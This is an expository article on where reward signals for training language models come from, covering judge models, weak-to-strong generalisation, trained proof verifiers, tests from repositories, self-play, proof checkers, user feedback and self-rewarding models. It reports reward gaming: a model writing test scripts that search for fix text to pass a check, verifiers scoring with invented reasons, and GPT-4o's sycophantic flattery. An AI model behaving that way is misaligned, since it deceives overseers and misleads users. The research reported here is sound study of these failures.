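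A more capable judge doesn't always produce a better policy. Replacing the judge in *QUBRIC* with a smaller, open 32-billion-parameter model left the policy about as good as before. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found larger differences when they trained the same small model with each of five judges on medical and scientific rubrics. Averaging the judges' scores was no better than using the best single judge. They got better results than with any single judge by giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out rollouts on which the judges disagreed strongly. This removes many errors that one judge makes alone, but not those that all five share.

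### When the policy is better than the judge

Gunjal, Liu and their colleagues trained policies with 7 and 4 billion parameters, and leading models were available to judge them. This kind of training transfers some of the judge's knowledge to the smaller model, which can improve until its answers are as good as any the judge can recognise. The strongest model starts near that limit because it has no stronger judge. A weaker judge will pass mistakes that it would make itself, and may fail a correct answer because it gets the question wrong.

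*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge weaker than the models it grades can badly distort a comparison. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers are used as the key. A model that gets all of those right, plus half of the rest, is 90% accurate. It also matches the key on 90% of the questions, because it shares the judge's mistakes on the remaining 10%, whereas a perfect model matches the key on only 80%. Among models that get right everything the judge does, the more accurate one always scores lower. In a real test, using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, as the key badly scrambled the ranking of ten leading models.

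The obvious remedy is to buy some expert labels and use them to correct the judge. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers is correct. Experts label *n* random answers, with *s* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The judge gives its own verdicts $\tilde s$ on those answers and on a great many others. A corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \lambda \cdot \text{mean}_{\text{unlabelled}}(\tilde s) + \text{mean}_{\text{labelled}}(s - \lambda \tilde s)$$

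If the judge scores enough answers, the first term has almost no random error. The error in the second term depends on how much $s - \lambda\tilde s$ varies. With the best choice of λ, its variance is $(1-\rho^2)$ times the variance of *s*, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. The *n* expert labels are then worth as much as

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better with random samples of this kind. They also prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model answers correctly. The judge can therefore at most double the value of the labels, so no correction method can cut the number needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

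For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A judge that is no more accurate than the model makes at least 100 mistakes when grading those answers. The table shows three ways it could make exactly 100.

| The judge's 100 mistakes | $\rho^2$ | What 1,000 expert labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all 100 wrong answers | 0 | 1,000 |
| Passes 50 wrong answers and fails 50 correct ones | 0.20 | About 1,250 |
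| Fails 100 correct answers | 0.44 | 1,800 |

The judge in the last row catches every wrong answer, but half of the 200 answers it marks wrong are correct. When a good model makes few mistakes, a judge that is equally error-prone makes at least as many errors as there are mistakes to find. The judge agrees with the experts 90% of the time in every row, including the one where it is useless, so agreement rates like those in *QUBRIC* don't show how many labels a judge can save.

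In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the saving in labels was usually well below the limit. It exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The limit is higher for more accurate judges. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, this kind of correction can reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four.

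The theorem concerns measuring a model, not training one. An estimate of a model's accuracy must be right on average, but training only needs rewards that tend to favour better rollouts over worse ones in the same group. A judge that is less accurate than the policy can provide such rewards if its mistakes don't follow a pattern that the policy can learn. The theorem still matters for checking whether the training worked and deciding when to stop it, because both require measurement. Dorner and colleagues also assume that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. They make an exception for tasks that are much easier to judge than to do, and many proposals for training the strongest models rely on that exception.

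### Can a model recognise better work than it produces?

Motwani and colleagues turned the generation-verification gap into something measurable. A model writes *N* answers to a prompt and picks the one it considers best. If the picks are better on average than single answers, the model has a gap:

$$\bar V^{(N)} - \bar G > 0$$

Here $\bar V^{(N)}$ is the average quality of the picks and $\bar G$ is the average quality of a single answer. The researchers had two small open models write short stories, compare all the pairs and choose the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories to be better than single ones even with *N* = 2. The advantage grew with *N* and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

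They then used this ability for training, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. Instead of marking each story, the judge compares the eight rollouts in pairs, on one criterion at a time, and each rollout's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Comparing stories is easier for a judge than marking them, and there is always a winner even when all the stories are good. Every 100 steps, they add a new criterion to the existing ones and give it half the total weight. In a separate experiment with a single criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100.

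The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. Training with a fixed rubric and ordinary marks stopped helping within a few hundred steps, even though its reward kept rising. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the new method's stories beat the original model's in 73.9% of comparisons, compared with 57.5% for the fixed rubric.

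People had written the grading criteria, but no stronger model took part in the training. The result is good evidence that a grader only as strong as the model being trained can be enough to make progress, but it doesn't show how far that progress goes. The trained model won 40% of comparisons against the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, up from 12% before training, so it was still worse than a model twice its size. Judges also disagreed about the size of the gain. On another writing test, Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories in 59% of comparisons but gave them slightly lower marks than the original model's.

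### Training a grader for proofs

Some tasks have no useful gap to begin with. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained to get final answers right were poor judges of written proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. Their team at DeepSeek therefore trained a grader first, in these steps:

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed.
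2. A model, the *verifier*, learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's flaws and give a score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.
3. The verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. Mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's analyses, and a second grader, the *meta-verifier*, learned to do the same. Its score became a factor in the verifier's reward.
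4. A proof-writing model then trained with the verifier's scores as its reward.

Step 3 raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores stayed as accurate as before.

The proof writer also had to assess its own work. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. For a worthless proof, it gets 0.24 if it accurately describes the flaws and gives itself 0, but nothing if it gives itself 1. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so the model gains from admitting failure but gains much more from fixing the proof. The reward is calculated as if the verifier's score were correct, so the proof writer learns to agree with the verifier even where the verifier is wrong.

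As the proofs improved, their flaws became subtler and took the mathematicians longer to find. DeepSeek first helped by showing the mathematicians several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. They then mostly had to check whether the flaws listed in the analyses were real, which the meta-verifier had learned to do.

DeepSeek therefore automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier runs several checks on every analysis that reports a flaw. Such an analysis counts only if most of the checks confirm it. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If the checks confirm no flaws, the proof gets a 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to mathematicians. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and DeepSeek says the labels agreed well with experts'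 judgements in quality checks.

Repeating the analysis makes the labels much better. If one analysis has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw, eight independent ones have a 94% chance of finding it at least once. But extra attempts won't help if the verifier can't detect the flaw at all. The proof then gets a label of 1, and training on that label teaches the next verifier to accept such proofs. The paper's main text doesn't report how many proofs mathematicians scored or how often they disagreed with the automatic labels, so it's hard to tell how much work the procedure saved or how many such errors got through.

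Mathematicians marked the final results, so the scores don't depend on the verifier's accuracy. With extensive search, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. This is the strongest evidence that a grader can keep up with a policy as people gradually do less of the labelling. But proofs suit the method unusually well, since a single flaw can invalidate a proof and a second grader can check whether that flaw is real. Stories suit it less well, because a story can be dull without any sentence being wrong.

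### Learning from a weaker teacher

A model can also end up better than its teacher. In 2023, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, which is several generations older. Huang and colleagues report that the resulting model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. OpenAI called this *weak-to-strong generalisation* and measured how far training on the weak labels moves the student from the teacher's score towards the score it would get with perfect labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 90% with perfect labels, a student that scores 75% with the teacher's labels has recovered half of the gap.

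The usual explanation is that the student already knows how to do the task from pretraining, and the labels only show it which task to do. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies this mathematically, as a way of drawing out latent knowledge. If so, weak supervision is better suited to getting a strong model to use abilities it already has than to teaching it abilities that neither model has.

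The labels also contain the teacher's mistakes, and a student that copies those mistakes gets worse. *Trust Functions* (2026) therefore filters the labels by learning when to trust the teacher. It also builds a chain in which each improved student teaches a larger one, which works better than having the original teacher train the largest student directly. A developer who uses each generation of models to help train the next is in a similar position.

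In that work and in OpenAI's, the student learned from labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning with few tasks, with noisy rewards and with rewards that the model generated itself. Some models improved on new problems while their training reward slowly rose. Others quickly reached the maximum reward by memorising and learned little that helped on new problems. Llama 3.2 3B failed in all three settings at first, but succeeded after further pretraining on relevant text and fine-tuning on worked reasoning. The researchers found that the fine-tuning was essential. A weak reward was enough only after the model had learned from better material, which people or other models had to write.

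*Easy-to-hard generalisation* is another way to train a model when no grader can reliably judge the hard tasks. People check tasks they can judge reliably, and the developer hopes that what a model learns from them carries over to harder ones. In 2024, for example, Sun and colleagues trained graders on easier mathematics problems and used them on harder ones. The hope is reasonable if good solutions to easy and hard problems have a lot in common. An algebra mistake is the same in a long proof as in a short one, but a hard problem may also require ideas that never come up in easy ones.

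### Do judges go out of date?

A developer who trains a judge on one generation of models will want to use it on the next. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works on olympiad-style mathematics problems. They sorted nine models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17 to 26% of the problems, and a stronger, mostly newer group, which solved 42 to 50%. They trained three judges in three ways. Each judge was given one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one.

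All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points. Training judges on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 points. Eight of the nine judges trained this way were more accurate on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models' answers, so the stronger models' answers weren't simply harder to judge. Judges trained on newer answers also lost little accuracy on older ones.

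Updating an existing judge recovers much of the loss. Singh and colleagues took the judges that had learned from the weaker models and trained them further on the stronger models' answers, using one of the three methods.

| Judge | Change in accuracy from weaker to stronger models' answers, before and after the update (points) | Deficit against a judge trained only on stronger models' answers, before and after (points) |
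|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.5, −2.9 | 7.0, 3.3 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.6, −0.4 | 4.3, 0.0 |
| Mistral 24B | −3.2, −0.8 | 4.4, 0.7 |

New questions often reduced the judges' accuracy more than new models did. Almost all the judges were less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training, in one case by more than 10 points, even though the questions came from the same collection. This is a concern for easy-to-hard generalisation, because a judge that loses this much accuracy on similar problems may well lose more on new problems that are also harder.

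A loss of a few points is tolerable if the developer can retrain the judge regularly. Singh and colleagues could do so easily because every problem had a known answer, so they knew which of the two responses was correct. For research plans or legal advice, someone able to judge the improved work would have to supply new labels whenever the policy improved.

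## Do tests, proof checkers and real-world outcomes remove the dependence?

A test suite or proof checker applies the same rules to every policy, however strong, whereas a trained judge gets worse as the policy changes. Developers therefore prefer tests and proof checkers wherever a task allows them. The scoring is automatic, but someone still has to supply what the program checks against.

### What a passed test proves

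A failed test shows that a program is wrong, provided the test is right, but a passed test shows only that the program works on that input. In *Why Code, Why Now*, Zhao (2026) ranks learning problems by the quality of their feedback and puts program testing one level below formal proof, because tests eventually expose wrong programs but never confirm correct ones, whereas a proof checker settles every case at once.

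A program that gives the wrong result on 2% of inputs has a 67% chance of passing 20 random tests and earning the full reward. More tests would help, but people usually write them, and many human-written suites also reject correct programs.

### Building tasks from repositories

Programmers have already written a huge number of tests for their own purposes. On GitHub, they propose changes to a project through *pull requests*, which often link to a report of the problem and include tests for the fix. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, turned these into training tasks automatically:

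1. A language model separates the tests in a pull request from the fix. Pull requests without tests are of no use and drop out.
2. An agent installs the software and writes a script that runs the tests, or writes new tests if the existing ones are hard to run.
3. The script runs on the code before and after the fix. It must fail on the first version and pass on the second, or the agent has to revise it.
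4. Another model call rejects scripts that tell the two versions apart without running the code.

The last step is needed because an agent can satisfy step 3 with a script that searches the source files for the text of the fix. Such a script would reject any correct fix with different wording. When Claude Opus 4.5 built environments for 320 pull requests, 85% of its scripts distinguished the two versions, but only 78% also passed step 4. The model building the environments had exploited the check in step 3, as a policy can exploit its grader.

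Chen and colleagues obtained 807,693 tasks from 33.3 million pull requests. Buying that many would cost over $160 million at $200 each, the low end of the prices start-ups quoted. Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on a multilingual bug-fixing benchmark from about 32% to 42%. Some task descriptions are still ambiguous, and some tests don't match the descriptions. The researchers trained a model to spot these faults, but it is right only 79% of the time, so the exact number of faulty tasks is unknown.

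The method avoids writing new tasks by reusing work that programmers had already done. Only about one pull request in 41 became a task, and the filters removed very large changes, which probably include much of the hardest work. *GLM-5* describes a similar collection of more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes one of more than 100,000 in twelve. The KAT-Coder team's agent raised the share of successful builds from 16.5% to 57.2%, but the team warns that simple checks can approve an environment that never runs the intended tests.

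Some newer methods need less from each project. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), an agent writes a task around a whole project and revises the description, reference solution and tests until they are consistent. The project must still come with its own test suite. In *ProgramGym* (2026), the policy must reproduce an existing program from scratch. The original program provides the correct output, so nobody has to write an answer key, but somebody had to write the program. A version that is better than the original also can't earn a higher reward.

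Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, replace human tests with a stronger model. This model changes some code and describes the change, then tries to reproduce it from the description alone. If enough lines of the first version reappear in the second, the attempt becomes a training example for a smaller model. At the scales they tried, these examples were as useful as ones checked with tests. But the smaller model learns by imitating the stronger one, whose ability largely limits how good it can get.

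### Absolute Zero

A policy can also write its own tasks if a program can compute the answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write and solve puzzles about short Python programs. Each puzzle hides the program, its input or its output, and shows the other two.

For example, a program might double every number in a list and add up the results, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. In a *deduction* task, the model gets the program and the input and has to predict the output, 12. In an *abduction* task, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces 12, such as [1, 2, 3] or [6]. In an *induction* task, it gets several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write a program that also works on hidden examples.

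When the model proposes a program and an input, Python runs them to produce the output. The task is valid if the program finishes without an error, avoids a list of unsafe packages and gives the same output twice. The model then attempts the task several times, and Python checks each answer. If $\bar r$ is the share of correct attempts, the reward for setting the task is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

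The model earns a reward of 0.875 for setting a task that it solves once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it solves seven times. It earns nothing for impossible or trivial tasks, so it learns to set tasks that it can only just solve.

Training started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The table compares the resulting model with others trained from variants of the same 7-billion-parameter model.

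| Model | Training tasks from outside | Coding score | Mathematics score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before training | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Absolute Zero had the best average score without training on any human-written tasks, but two models trained on human-written mathematics problems beat it at mathematics. Its mathematics score rose by 15 points although it had practised only on code. Much of that rise probably came from better use of what the model had learned in pretraining, since it can't have learned geometry from practising on Python.

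Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model stopped improving, while the larger two kept improving past 200 steps. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve tasks, not to set them, the average fell by just 1.4 points.

People supplied the Python interpreter, the three kinds of puzzle, the validity rules and the pretraining text, but nothing for each new task, so the method does reduce dependence. But the reward covers only questions that a short, predictable program can answer. Zhao and colleagues excluded programs with random outputs because their answers are harder to check. *LongZero* (2026) notes that the successors of Absolute Zero also set short tasks. To set a question about a long report, the model must invent the whole report and keep it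 consistent with the answer.

### Bugs that the model plants itself

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of self-play can't teach a model anything beyond the rules of its environment and what it already knows. Its example is a person learning from a Python interpreter alone, who could master Python but would never find out how people build a database or a web server.

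Their own system therefore works inside real software projects. One copy of the model plants a bug by deleting code or undoing an earlier change, and weakens the tests that would have caught it. Another copy sees which tests were weakened and has to make the original versions of those tests pass again. Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed before the bug and fail after it, and that every file the first copy changed contributes to the failure.

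After this training, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 10.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it beat a model trained on human-written problem reports and tests from the same projects. This is good evidence that a model can set itself more useful tasks than the ones people prepared.

The system needs no problem reports or instructions for running the tests, but it still relies on tests that people wrote, since the test files for each bug must already exist in the project. It also benefits from the project's history. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, the model mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. The best results came from mixing deletions with reversals of programmers' past changes. Rewarding the model for bugs of the right difficulty made almost no difference.

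The size of the gain may also depend on the starting point. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented the method with a different model and only 101 source problems. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, a gain close to the variation between repeated evaluations. The score reached 31.7% when a stronger model supplied solutions to bugs that the policy couldn't fix and the tasks were chosen to suit the policy. Wei and colleagues started from a model with no previous reinforcement learning, which may have had more room to improve.

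Self-set tasks also work in other software. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), an agent explores simulated everyday apps, sets itself tasks and learns to complete them. A 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored 59.67, compared with 62.65 for one trained on human-written tasks. The gap was larger in other tests. People built the apps, and a reward from the simulation shows only that the agent can complete tasks in the simulation.

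### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a program can check a solution that no person has seen. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned to write proofs in the formal language Lean. At each step, AlphaProof receives what remains to be proved and chooses a *tactic*, a short command that might simplify an expression or split the problem in two. Lean carries out the tactic or rejects it. Each tactic subtracts one point, so a 12-step proof scores −12 and a shorter proof scores higher. When a problem splits into parts, only the longest branch counts.

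AlphaProof learns from attempts that end in a complete proof or disproof. A final check confirms that the proof has no gaps and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no person has to read it.

AlphaProof needed many problems to practise on, but few existed in Lean. The team collected about a million problems in ordinary language and trained a version of Google's Gemini to translate them into Lean. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand and explained their reasoning for around 50. Gemini trained on these, then on those of its own translations that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to an expert's version. It eventually produced about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. The translation took the equivalent of around 100,000 days of computing on one Google AI chip, compared with 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning.

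Many translations were wrong. In a test on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the model translated 60% correctly on its first attempt, ranging from 81% in algebra to 33% in combinatorics. These errors did little harm in training. If a translation leaves out the word "positive", for example, the result is a different and perhaps false statement, but still a precise one, and AlphaProof can learn from proving a statement or disproving it.

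Translation errors matter much more when someone wants to use the result. A checked proof certifies the formal statement, which may not be what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a familiar-looking formula can mean something unexpected. A translator can also write contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. If a problem asks for all numbers with some property, a careless formal version may accept "all numbers with that property" as the answer, which can be proved correct in one line.

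For the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five it attempted, after two to three days of extra training on each. For that training, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, including simpler and more general ones. Another system solved the geometry problem, and the two systems' combined score matched a silver medallist's.

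Proof checkers now certify much harder results. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to approximate the best solution to many problems. The proof came with a version in Lean, a proof checker. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, which had a Lean version a day later. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* reports that on November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Both proofs have Lean versions.

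A mathematician who doubts one of these results can check the formal statement and its definitions and let Lean check the proof, which is far less work than checking a long proof by hand. Experts had also agreed for years on the statements of these famous conjectures. The proofs show that a checker can remain a reliable grader on problems that no person had been able to solve, whatever rewards the models that produced them were trained on.

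A proof checker can't measure whether a theorem is important. Hubert and colleagues say that research mathematics also involves building new theories, and they regard a sense of what is interesting or beautiful as an open problem. A person, or a model that learned from people, still has to decide what is worth proving. Outside mathematics and some software, there is often no formal statement to check.

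### Forecasts and experiments

Nobody can prove in advance that a drug will work or that a party will win an election, but people can eventually observe the outcome. Rewards based on such outcomes depend partly on luck, often come late, and can be hard to trace to a particular action.

Luck can hide which of two forecasters is better. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 70% gets an average score of 0.21 and a forecast of 60% gets 0.22. But the 60% forecast scores better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. It takes about 340 such questions to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence.

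Extra rollouts can't average this luck away, because every rollout on a question is scored against the same outcome. If the event happens, the highest forecast in the group gets the best reward, even if it was overconfident. Averaging out the luck requires more questions, and each one takes time to resolve.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, avoided waiting for outcomes by using past events that the model didn't know about. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 questions, most of them written by a model. They also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which exaggerates tiny differences between forecasts. The average of seven forecasts from the trained model was about as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1 and better calibrated. Past events can supply a lot of training data, but they can't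 show whether a policy's plan for the next ten years is any good.

Rewards can also come from past laboratory results. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) at FutureHouse trained a 24-billion-parameter model called ether0 on 640,730 chemistry problems based on experimental data. The rewards were immediate because chemists had already done the experiments. The problems covered properties such as a molecule's smell and whether it can pass from the blood into the brain. The model did better than leading general models and human experts at designing molecules.

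New experiments are much slower. DeepSeek's R1-Zero needed about 5.3 million rewards. A laboratory that ran 1,000 experiments a day would take more than 14 years to provide that many. The cause of a failure can also be unclear, since a reaction may fail because the policy chose the wrong molecule or because a chemical was contaminated. Repeating the experiment helps distinguish the two but takes more laboratory time.

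### What users do

Users respond faster than laboratories, and a popular product has millions of them. The coding tool Cursor suggests the next edit while a programmer types. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), its developers explain how they trained the model on whether people accepted its suggestions. In their example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability *p* of being accepted, the average reward for showing it is

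$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. With over 400 million requests a day, Cursor could release a new version and collect enough data for the next update within about two hours.

This works well because the programmer can see the whole suggestion and usually knows what should come next. But acceptance shows only that the edit looked right at the time. A bug may not appear until months later, when nobody connects it with that suggestion.

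The same weakness caused a public failure at OpenAI. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It could not isolate the effect of the new reward because it had changed several things at once.

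The new model did well on OpenAI's usual tests, which included none specifically for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The correct warning came from human judgement, which disagreed with the measurements.

More ratings would not have solved this, because if people tend to prefer agreement, a million ratings will show that preference more clearly than a thousand. A better reward would have been based on whether the advice helped, perhaps weeks later, but then the results would have been delayed and their causes uncertain, as in an experiment.

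### Predicting text that people have already written

Ordinary text can also provide rewards without new labels. Instead of predicting the next token directly, as in pretraining, the policy reasons first and receives a reward if the reasoning leads to a better prediction. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe several versions. One called RPT rewards a correct prediction of the next token, and RLPT does the same for longer passages. Another, RLP, rewards the amount of information that the reasoning adds, which one can write as

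$$r = \log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text, reasoning}) - \log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text})$$

Suppose the next number in a physics textbook is the result of a calculation. If the model gives the correct number a probability of 10% without reasoning and 40% with it, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. Reasoning that makes the correct number less likely gets a negative reward.

He and colleagues class these as external rewards because the answer comes from the text rather than the model's own confidence. Trillions of tokens are available, and nobody has to grade them. DuPO instead has a model reconstruct the original input from its own output, as one might check a translation by translating it back. Nemotron-CrossThink turns questions and answers from the web into multiple-choice tasks.

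These methods need no new human work for each reward, but all the answers come from people. The reward measures agreement with the text, so if a textbook contains a mistake, the policy gets a higher reward for predicting the mistake than for calculating correctly. Such rewards may well help a model learn more from what people have written, but they give it no way to check an idea that nobody has written down, such as a solution to an unsolved problem.

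### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who helped create AlphaProof, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, think models should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used up most of the best human data, or soon will, and that such data does not contain new theorems or technologies.

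Silver and Sutton also object that a person usually scores an answer before anyone has acted on it, which they call *prejudgement*. A policy trained this way can't discover ideas that are better than its graders realise. They would rather judge a cake recipe by how the cake tastes than by how the recipe reads. They propose that agents learn over long periods from measurements such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. People would still set the goals. For a goal such as "improve my fitness", a network would choose and combine suitable measurements, then adjust the combination in response to the user's feedback.

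AlphaProof supports the point about prejudgement, because its reward doesn't depend on whether a mathematician likes the proof. The system that Wei and colleagues trained on its own bugs also supports it, because it overtook one trained on tasks that people had prepared. But both learned in software that can run huge numbers of attempts quickly and restart after each one. The forecasting and chemistry systems avoided waiting for real-world results by learning from existing ones. None of these examples shows an agent learning a difficult task mainly from new events in the physical world.

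The GPT-4o episode shows a problem with the proposal. Users rated the answers after reading them, so their ratings were a measured consequence of what the model did. But the ratings were collected too early, and they measured how people felt rather than whether they were better off. Other measurements can mislead too. An agent rewarded for lowering someone's resting heart rate could recommend a drug that slows the heart instead of more exercise.

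Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct such mistakes. That may work when users notice the harm, but flattery is a mistake that many users enjoy. Someone would still have to check whether the chosen measurements match what people want. This takes far less labour than grading every rollout, because one choice of measurement can determine millions of rewards, though a bad choice can make all of those rewards wrong.

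## Can a model reward itself?

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University, 2024) gives two reasons why a reward model may limit the policy it trains. If people can't recognise work much better than their own, a reward model trained on their choices may hold the policy at roughly human level. Developers also normally freeze the reward model before reinforcement learning begins, so it can't improve along with the policy. Yuan and colleagues therefore had one model write the answers and judge them, hoping that it would get better at both.

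The generation-verification gap weakens the first argument. People's ability to judge limits the policy, and on many tasks they judge better than they perform. But this is still a limit, and a model that could supply its own reward might get past it.

### Marking its own answers

Yuan and colleagues began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of marking. A model had written the marking examples, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. Each round of training then had four steps:

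1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy marks each answer three times, giving up to five points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The reward is the average mark, $r(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} s_j(x,y)$.
4. The best and worst answers to each prompt form a pair, and the policy trains on the pairs.

The last step uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Its loss is the one for training a reward model on comparisons, with the score of an answer replaced by how much more probable the answer has become:

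$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log g(y_w) - \beta \log g(y_l)\big)$$

Here *g*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* under the policy divided by its probability under the reference copy, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the policy close to that copy.

After fine-tuning, the model won 9.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, and after two rounds of self-rewarding it won 20.4%. It also became a better judge: its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% of pairs to 81.7%. Without the marking examples, the fine-tuned model had agreed on only 65.1%, so most of the improvement in judging came from human rankings, before the model had rewarded itself.

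The answers also more than doubled in length, which may have helped them win. On a test marked out of 10, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics and tries judging each step of a solution instead.

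### Voting on the answer

Mathematics problems have short final answers, so a model can be rewarded by a majority vote over its own answers instead of by grading them itself. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question and treated the most common one as correct. They trained the model on 32 of these samples, with a reward of 1 for each that matched the most common answer and 0 for the rest. The method is called "test-time" because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers. The table shows accuracy on the AIME competition and the average over four tests.

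| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9%, 40.2% | 31.1%, 54.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9%, 46.7% | 53.8%, 64.5% |
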